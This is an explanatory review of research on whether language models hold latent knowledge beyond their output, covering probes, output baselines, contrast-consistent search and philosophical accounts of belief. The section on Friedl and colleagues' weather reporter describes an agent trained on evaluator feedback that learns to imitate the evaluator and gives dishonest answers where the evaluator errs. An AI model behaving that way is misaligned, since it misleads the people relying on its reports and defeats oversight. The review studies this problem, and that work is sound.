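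The 2002 account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, which a language model may lack. Chalmers mentions a later variant that avoids this problem, and he applies the idea of in-between belief to AI. Consistently giving the same wrong answer suggests that a model has a false belief, but a model whose answer changes with the prompt may have no stable belief, or only beliefs relative to a context. Information is similarly relative to a task in Elga and Rayo's access tables.

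### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes, in effect, to carry out Lewis's project on AI systems. He calls this propositional interpretability, because it describes a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. A list of active concepts is not enough for this, since "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". The proposition alone is not enough either, since a system that represents the proposition that an earthquake has happened might believe it or might be aiming to make it true.

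Chalmers's central challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that uses the computational facts about an AI to list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, a short log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. Researchers have one advantage over Lewis's interpreter, because they can record nearly everything that happens inside a network, which nobody can do with Karl's brain.

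Probes can supply some of the entries, such as the board positions in OthelloGPT and the propositions that Feng and colleagues decoded, and interventions make these more credible. But Chalmers points out that researchers have to choose what to probe for in advance, so a probe would miss a thought nobody anticipated. Training a probe also takes examples whose truth value the researcher already knows, which are easy to get for a board game but much harder in realistic cases. Probes can detect something like belief, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

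Other methods have different gaps. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break hidden states into many features without using labels. They can find features that nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts and seldom whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what led to the answer.

According to *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, Quine's problem threatens the very idea of a log. If incompatible sets of attitudes fit a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, there "may be no unique sequence" of beliefs and desires to recover, and the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that supporters of the project must either give up the interpretationist view of belief or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

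How much this matters depends on how far the competing logs differ. In the betting example, both interpreters would record the same refusal and the same stated probability, and would differ over one degree of belief and one desire. The abstract contains no example of two equally good logs for a real system, let alone two that differ on something as simple as the capital of Australia. It gives a reason to ask for an argument that the log is unique, but not yet a reason to think most entries would be arbitrary.

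### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that current probes can show which attitude they have detected. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. For example, a lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, and base every argument on that, without believing it.

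An acceptance can influence what a model writes, turn up across many subjects and fit together with other acceptances, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A probe trained to sort statements into true and false can't show this difference unless someone varies the evidence and the stakes. The same goes for fragmented belief, where a system believes different things in different contexts.

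Friedman and Duede claim that existing probes "seem far too coarse-grained" for these distinctions, so better experiments may be possible. A researcher could present the same statement with weak or strong evidence, and with trivial or serious consequences, and apply a probe each time. They say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. The results would also need careful interpretation, because a readout that changed between prompts might reflect an acceptance or a belief confined to one context.

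Their alternative starts from behaviour. They borrow an argument from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They propose that researchers treat conversation as a language model's environment and vary its instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. They also recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In one of their examples, a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues, models gave opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics and made related choices, such as between single-use and reusable utensils. Both their opinions and their choices shifted after they had debated an issue or read about it.

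Friedman and Duede point out that researchers can state this result without assuming that the models have beliefs, and their programme largely sets aside whether they do. It could establish when a model will say "Canberra" and when it will say "Sydney", which may be all that a developer needs. But to find out whether a latent knowledge claim is true, we would still need an account of how behaviour bears on belief.

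### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief can predict many of a model's answers. They studied nine language models in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves from transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Each setting had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. One prompt was for a probability, two were for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 were for a yes-or-no decision.

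Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, one prompt was an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. A third was a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. Someone who simply maximises expected value would answer "yes" to all three once their degree of belief that the patient had the disease reached 20 percent.

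The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

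For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent) and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. The best models remained predictable on types of decision and subjects that Smolin and Wilder left out when fitting the formula. Giving each case a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, which supports the idea that one belief underlies all the answers.

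For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. In an invented example, if the inferred belief ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 91 percent, the share is (0.91 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5), or about 91 percent. An observer can therefore learn most of what one of these models believes about a patient by asking it for the probability.

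The stated probability also sets the scale of z. The yes-or-no decisions mainly fix the order of the beliefs, because the formula would predict exactly the same decisions if every z were spread out along the log-odds scale and α and β were adjusted to compensate. Smolin and Wilder choose the scale on which the stated probability equals z on average. So a model's choices can show that it thinks one patient more likely to be ill than another, but the claim that it gives the first patient a 60 percent chance rests partly on taking its own report at face value. An interpreter could instead assume that the model follows its instructions exactly, and read the numbers from the odds at which its decisions change. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, but weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one.

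Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models' decisions carried information about the right answer that the inferred belief missed. For highly capable models, the remaining association between decisions and the right answer was below 5 percent on their relative measure. This bears on latent knowledge because the association would have been larger if a model's decisions had tracked kidney disease much better than its inferred belief did.

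The belief depends on the run as well as the model. The prompts asked for reasoning before each answer, and a model's reasoning can reach different conclusions on different runs. In a further test, two models each wrote five passages of reasoning about the same case and gave five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the passages. "The model believes this patient is ill" may therefore be true of one conversation and false of another with the same model and patient.

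None of these results involve hidden states. Suppose a probe of those states indicated that a patient was ill when all 16 answers implied that the patient was not. An interpreter who follows Davidson would say that the model did not believe the patient was ill and that the probe had found unused information. One who follows Lewis could take the probe into account, but would have to explain why the belief affected none of the answers.

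### What near-optimal choices reveal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues mathematically that, for some agents, choices alone determine a model of the world. It considers an agent that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. It describes the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A change, or intervention, alters a variable, for instance by fixing its value, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

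Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of such changes, its choices almost always determine the whole network for the variables that affect its score, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate network. The errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

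The proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 30 percent. An experimenter who controls the weather tells the agent that she will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent puts the ordinary chance of rain at p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. If it starts taking the umbrella when q reaches 0.125, then 0.125 + 0.875p = 0.3, so p = 0.2. The experimenter can therefore work out the agent's estimate from its choices, without asking for a forecast or looking inside it.

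This calculation relies on knowing the agent's threshold. If the threshold were 47.5 percent, the same switch would give p = 0.4, so the behaviour again fits more than one combination of belief and desire. A second experiment can measure the threshold. If the experimenter makes it rain with probability q and keeps it dry otherwise, the agent switches when q equals its threshold, whatever it believes about ordinary weather. But both experiments assume that the agent cares about rain itself rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as other people carrying umbrellas. Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility function, the rule that scores each outcome, as given.

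They also idealize by assuming that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment, that its best decision depends on the environment, and that its decisions don't affect the variables that determine its score. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold for agents that cope with fewer changes, but researchers could recover only part of the network from such agents. The result concerns the information in the agent's choices, so it doesn't imply that the agent contains a separate structure for a probe to find.

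The theorem helps least in the cases that motivate most latent knowledge claims. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is not close to optimal at naming capitals, at least on this question, so the theorem does not determine what it believes about Australia. If the model is pursuing some other goal very well, such as giving the answer most people would give, an observer would have to know that goal before inferring the model's beliefs from its choices.

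### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use the same kind of diagram to study agents whose goals are uncertain. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about these measurements and reward the correct ones. They can't check answers about sunshine this way because they have no measurement of it, but the agent may be able to infer it from the rest of the report. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest without being truthful.

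One encouraging result of theirs is that if the agent's observations are enough to determine the truth, a sufficiently capable agent's best guess will be correct, so its honest answers will be exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty. But someone or something has to evaluate the answers, and the agent may instead learn to predict the evaluator's judgment, like the reporter in the diamond vault that gives the answer a human viewer would reach.

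For example, suppose the weather reporter's evaluator counts every dry day as sunny, and this is correct for every report in training, so an honest agent and one that imitates the evaluator earn the same rewards. After training, reports start to arrive from a foggy coast. On one dry day, both agents infer from the cool, still air that there is only a 10 percent chance of sunshine. The honest agent answers that it is not sunny, and the imitator answers that it is. They have the same definite belief about the weather, but only the honest agent reports it.

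The general theorem covers training methods that rely on an evaluator's feedback about answers and that may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This is because the goals of matching the truth and matching the evaluator have the same optimal policies throughout training. An agent with the second goal will answer dishonestly in some of the cases where the evaluator errs. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, the outcome is worse, because every optimal agent then learns to imitate the evaluator.

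The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover training methods that favour honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide feedback, which would require reading what the agent believes about sunshine. A probe trained on the evaluator's labels could have the same problem, since it might track what a simulated speaker would say.

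On the foggy coast, an interpreter who sees only the answer "sunny" can explain it in two ways. The agent may believe it is sunny and want to tell the truth, or it may believe it is not sunny and want to match the evaluator. If the agent also had to predict how much electricity solar panels would produce, and had a reason to get this right, its prediction could show which explanation is correct. But if it only ever answers questions for the evaluator, its behaviour may never show this, and only facts about its internal computation could.

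Friedl and colleagues can say that the dishonest agent has a definite belief because they build one into the setup. They assume that the agent has its own causal model of the world, that it makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they acknowledge that honesty may be hard even to define without this shared division. An agent might, for example, predict the weather from the intensity of light at hundreds of wavelengths and have no variable for whether the sun is shining. On a hazy afternoon, it could have a definite expectation for every wavelength but no definite belief about whether it is sunny.

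## Do hidden states hold more knowledge than the output?

Testing the claim that a language model knows more than its output shows requires a measure of knowledge that applies to both hidden states and output. Early evidence lacked such a measure. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained a linear classifier on hidden states at the tokens that contain a model's answer, and it detected errors better than existing methods did. But a classifier might detect that "Sydney" is an unreliable answer without any information about which city is the capital of Australia.

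### Counting correctly ranked pairs

Gekhman and colleagues proposed a measure of knowledge that works for any readout that scores answers. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score them all, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to that readout, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and a share of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

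In this invented example, two correct and three incorrect answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" make six pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Output probability ranks "Canberra" above "Melbourne" and "Perth", and "The city of Canberra" above only "Perth". That makes three correct pairs out of six, so the model's knowledge measured by output probability is 0.5. The probe makes one mistake, ranking "Sydney" above "The city of Canberra", so the model's knowledge measured by the probe is 5/6, or about 0.83.

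On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal readout has a statistically significantly higher average score than every readout that uses only output probabilities. The relative gap in the example is 67 percent, because five pairs is 67 percent more than three. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so detecting which questions are hard does not raise a readout's score.

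Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had a language model judge which were correct. They compared a linear probe with three output readouts: the probability of the answer, the same probability normalised for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The probe did best for every model and type of question. Its lead over the best output readout averaged 40 percent, with 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the lead was 12.5 percent.

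The best output readout was always the probability of "True". Without it, Llama would have appeared to hide considerably more.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave two correct and four incorrect answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Answer probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, length-normalised probability two, the probability of "True" five, and the probe all eight. By the pairwise measure, Gemma's knowledge was therefore perfect relative to the probe. Yet the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and it scored "Volvo" at 0.080, barely above "BMW Group" at 0.065. At a threshold of one half, the probe would reject all six answers. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only ranking every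 correct answer above every incorrect one, which may fall well short of what people usually mean by knowing.

### Answers the model never gave

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the samples did not include it. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked this answer above every incorrect one, though the model had never produced it. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

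This is evidence that the model can recognise the answer, but not that it can recall it. The researchers took the reference answer from a database and gave it to the model, and the probe read the hidden states the model then computed. The hidden states for the question alone may not have contained the answer. The 9 percent figure also comes from comparing the probe with sampling, a weaker baseline than the probability of "True". On some of these questions, the model might have recognised the answer if asked to check it.

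The probe improved accuracy modestly. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, 21.2 percent of their answers were correct. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3 percent, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7 percent. The probe would have reached 32.0 percent if the reference answer had been added to the candidates whenever sampling missed it, but that requires already having the correct answer.

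### One correct answer in fifty

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* tests whether a model learns facts faster when it already has latent knowledge of them. It counts a fact as latent if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match 800 medical terms with their identifiers in a standard vocabulary, such as "ataxia" with HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right identifier for 2.8 percent of the terms. It learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and other facts after 11.4. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning speed after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical sources.

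The samples therefore detected a real difference between facts, but the definition works less well for facts with few plausible answers. The vocabulary has almost 19,000 entries, so 50 random guesses would include the right one only about 0.3 percent of the time. But a model that guessed at random among ten Australian cities would have a 99.5 percent chance of naming Canberra at least once in 50 tries, and would then count as having latent knowledge of the capital.

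Luck also affects whether sampling finds a rare answer. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in 50 samples is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is 92 percent for p = 0.05, but only 39 percent for p = 0.01. Two researchers who each sample the same model 50 times could easily disagree about whether it can produce an answer it gives one time in a hundred.

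A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a model usually answers "Sydney" but answers "Canberra" 30 percent of the time. Fifty samples will almost certainly include "Canberra", so the fact is latent by the sampling definition. But if the model also gives every correct answer a higher probability of "True" than every incorrect one, its output already ranks all the pairs correctly. No probe can do better, so nothing is hidden by the pairwise definition. The reverse happened in the 9 percent of questions where the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples but the probe ranked it first.

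### Showing the model its options

Armstrong and colleagues also find that hidden states do better than output, but their output baseline is weaker. They use 50 labelled questions to estimate a correctness direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then score each answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Their output baseline is the length-normalised probability of each answer, which did worse than the probability of "True" in every test by Gekhman and colleagues.

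On four-option school science questions, using the direction to choose answers gave 61.1 percent accuracy for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, against 41.0 percent for the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 59.0 percent, against about 46 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their output reflects. On trivia questions, however, using the direction to choose among five answers the model had written gave 35.3 percent accuracy, slightly below the 36.0 percent from choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers attribute this to the written answers being longer and more varied than those used to estimate the direction.

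Answer probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular string of words, which depends on more than whether the words are true. A correct but unusually worded answer can score below a wrong answer in familiar words. A model may also divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Canberra, in the ACT", so that no single version scores well. Researchers could instead list the options beside letters in the prompt and score each option by the probability the model gives its letter. Each answer would then be a single token, and the model could compare all the candidates before choosing. Researchers wouldn't need to supply labels or read the model's hidden states. Unless the direction also beats a baseline like this, its lead over answer probability doesn't show that the hidden states hold knowledge missing from the output.

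The same idea could test the results of Gekhman and colleagues, although their questions are open-ended and can have hundreds of candidate answers. A prompt could show the model one pair of answers at a time rather than every candidate, such as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" for the Volvo question, and ask which is right. The study's three output readouts score each candidate separately, so none of them has the model compare two answers directly.

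The direction outperformed answer probability most on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Answer probability chose the right answer only 29 to 40 percent of the time, and a direction estimated from 50 of the benchmark's questions did 38 to 52 percentage points better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on measures of uncertainty fail to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, so a successful probe there probably detects something other than the model's confidence, though not necessarily truth. When Armstrong and colleagues estimated the direction from science questions, the improvement on TruthfulQA for three small models was only 5 to 13 points. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on labelled examples from TruthfulQA itself, and a readout can also learn from these what kind of answer the benchmark tends to count as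 correct, such as a flat denial.

### Predicting errors with and without the output

Many studies test whether hidden states can predict that a model's answer is wrong. Such predictions are useful, but they may only reflect uncertainty already visible in the output. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three sets of questions, largely because the probes were better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to answers were closer to how often those answers were right. On two of the sets, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other confidently.

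Liu and colleagues also point out that the probes had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on labelled questions and answers, its output became more accurate than a probe of the original model on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, but remained 1.7 points less accurate on the third. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the result doesn't show what the original output contained, but it makes the probe's advantage less surprising.

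In a more direct test, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first build the best error detector they can without hidden states and then add them. Their baseline combines the answer, its wording and format, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, and the prompt. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, they had to name entries in two catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors:

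| Model and task | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states improved detection every time, but they added least on the identifier task, where they did best by themselves, because most of what they contributed there was already available elsewhere. The gain also depended on the baseline. Llama tends to explain its choice, and when Li and colleagues added its full response to the multiple-choice baseline, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Removing the token probabilities and repeated samples increased the gain but made the combined detector worse. The choice of probe mattered too. On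 Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a linear probe added 0.0289, while a small neural network added only 0.0045, which was not clearly different from zero.

A baseline can also be too strong to represent the knowledge in a model's output. On the identifier task, a classifier that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's response reached an AUROC of 0.9826. The same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so the classifier could learn from the labels which ones exist. This is fine for an error detector, but it means part of the baseline's performance came from the researchers' labels rather than Qwen's output. The small gain of 0.0016 therefore doesn't settle how much more knowledge Qwen's hidden states contain than its output.

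Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested 13 models to see how much of a probe's signal repeats the model's output confidence. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Controlling for the model's highest next-token probability and the size of the hidden state removed an average of 57.7 percent of the correlation between probe scores and loss. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.282 with these controls, and to 0.196 with another for how widely the model spread its probability over tokens.

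What remained varied greatly between models. It was 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B, close to what untrained or mislabelled probes can achieve, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in several Pythia models. A probe trained on ordinary text also caught some wrong answers that the model's confidence missed. When each method flagged 20 percent of answers, the errors that only the probe caught made up 11 to 13 percent of all errors in seven of nine tests. Hidden states can therefore add information beyond output confidence, but Carmichael measures this mainly by token loss, which is different from truth. If a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model gives the word "Sydney" a high probability, its loss is low even though the statement is false.

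### Does a model represent whether it is right?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a reason to expect probes for correctness to perform weakly. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so that outcome must be present in its hidden states by the time it starts to write. Correctness is a relation between the model's output and the world, and the model need not represent it. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, the answer "Canberra" would become wrong without any change in the model.

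The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this argument. Kazei compared probes of the hidden state just before the answer with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. The probes were 7.4 percentage points better at distinguishing questions the model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly. They were at most 3 points better at predicting whether the answer would be correct, a difference within the variation between test runs. Shifting the hidden states away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals hid little knowledge. This is unsurprising, since all the refused questions were about events after the model's training data ended.

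But a model's hidden states can indicate whether its answer is correct even if nothing requires them to. On questions about less well-known facts, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B improved predictions of correctness by about 25 points over the question alone, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly, which may have taught it to track its own reliability. These comparisons show that a probe finds information beyond what the question provides, but not whether the output provides the same information, because the baseline doesn't include output probabilities.

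Kazei's argument also applies less strongly to the pairwise test. To predict whether its own answer will be right, a model would need some record of how that answer relates to the facts, but to rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" it needs only information about Australia.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's hidden states contain information about its correctness that another model's hidden states lack. They trained probes to predict, from hidden states at the end of a question, whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes read the target's own hidden states, and others read those of a different model given the same question. If both kinds work equally well, they may only be detecting how hard the question is.

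On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over the other model's for either factual or mathematical questions. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict the target's success from signs that the other model would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the two models answered correctly. For factual questions, the target's own states had a consistent advantage, closing about 5 percent of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. They still had no advantage for mathematical questions.

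This test puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage because, whenever the two models disagree, a sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction about the target. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same disadvantage should also have appeared in mathematics. And if a model's hidden states do contain private signs of its own success, that is the kind of information the researchers were looking for. However, the advantage of using the target's own hidden states is small, and it concerns whether the model will be right, not what the right answer is.

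### How much knowledge comes from the labels?

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) look at cases where a model may never have seen the exact answer. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences about places and companies, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and compared the number it wrote with the prediction of a linear model trained on its hidden states. They scored both methods by how well each ranked the counties or companies.

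For common statistics such as population, the written answers were as good as the linear model or better. The linear model did much better on obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. It needed only 50 labelled examples to beat the written answers on nearly all variables. Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models know more than they say. Letting a model reason at length before answering didn't close the gap. A reasoning model that wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer was not consistently better than a similar model that wrote 8, and the linear model beat both on most variables.

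The linear model couldn't have memorised the answers, because the researchers tested it on counties in states that were missing from its training data. But it may have learned from the labels how to predict the answers from other information. Suppose a language model represents each county's income and region but has no information about overdue mortgages. Fifty labelled counties could be enough for the linear model to learn that overdue mortgages are more common where incomes are low. It could then use the language model's information about income to rank new counties fairly well, even though the language model alone would not know which counties had more overdue mortgages.

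Buckmann and colleagues ran two tests that help separate these contributions. In one, they trained a small neural network on every variable but one, then had it predict that variable without any labels for it. Its predictions were usually worse than the language model's written answers, so the hidden states did not hold different statistics in a common format that a readout could learn once and reuse. At least some of the original linear model's success depended on labels for the variable it was predicting.

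In the other test, they again used correct labels for the other variables, but for the missing variable they used the language model's own written answers as training labels. The resulting predictions beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points. No correct value of the target variable entered the training data, so this is better evidence that the information came from the language model. One possible explanation is that errors in the written answers partly cancel out when the network is trained on many counties. The answers for thousands of counties could then contain a pattern that is barely visible in any one answer. In that case, the network would be combining the model's hidden states with many of its written answers, rather than finding a fact about one county that the model had failed to express.

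The output baseline in this study was the text the model wrote, which tended to repeat a few values. When 3 and 4 percent are both likely answers, the model still has to write a single number, but its output probabilities could favor 4 more strongly for one county than for another. An average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would be a stronger baseline.

### Which differences survive a strong baseline

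Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible output readout, but that standard is too strong if the readouts have no limits. An unlimited output readout, like an unlimited probe, might recover the prompt and look up the answer in an atlas, and then no model would have hidden knowledge of anything. To be useful, the comparison has to include only reasonable ways of getting an answer from the model, just as the probe has to be limited to reasonable ways of reading its hidden states. Whether a model has hidden knowledge therefore depends on which readouts are allowed for its output and which are allowed for its hidden states.

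A claim that a model knows something it fails to express should be tested against several ways of reading the output, including lettered options, requests to check an answer, and written reasoning. Correctness directions have not met this standard, because on multiple-choice questions they have only been shown to beat answer probability. When used to rank answers about obscure facts, hidden states beat the strongest baseline tried so far, the probability of "True", in all four models, but the lead in Llama and Qwen is much smaller than the 40 percent average. A baseline that directly compares pairs of answers might reduce the lead further. On economic statistics, hidden states still do better than the output after the model reasons at length in writing, but the labels probably supply part of the knowledge.

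An error-detection baseline can include any useful information. When Li and colleagues added the models' full responses to the baseline, hidden states still improved the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by about 0.03 to 0.04. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain additional information about which answers are wrong, but they may not contain the right answers. A detector could flag "Sydney" as a likely error even if the model has no better answer.

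## Do different truth probes find the same thing?

If a language model has a single body of knowledge, sound probes should agree on what it knows. Most of the relevant research looks for a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. A probe for this direction should score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, even if all its training examples were about Spanish vocabulary.

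### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled statements depends on people knowing the answers, and it may learn their mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

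The researcher starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher records a hidden state from each. The two states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then turns each adjusted state into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the number for the "No" version, the probe's loss on that question is

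loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first case this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". If the probe swapped its two numbers, it would answer "no" with the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions, and suggested a way to choose between the two without labels.

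Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS's accuracy stayed above 82 percent. This looked like early evidence that a probe could find what a model knew even when its output was misleading.

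### Other properties satisfy the same condition

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

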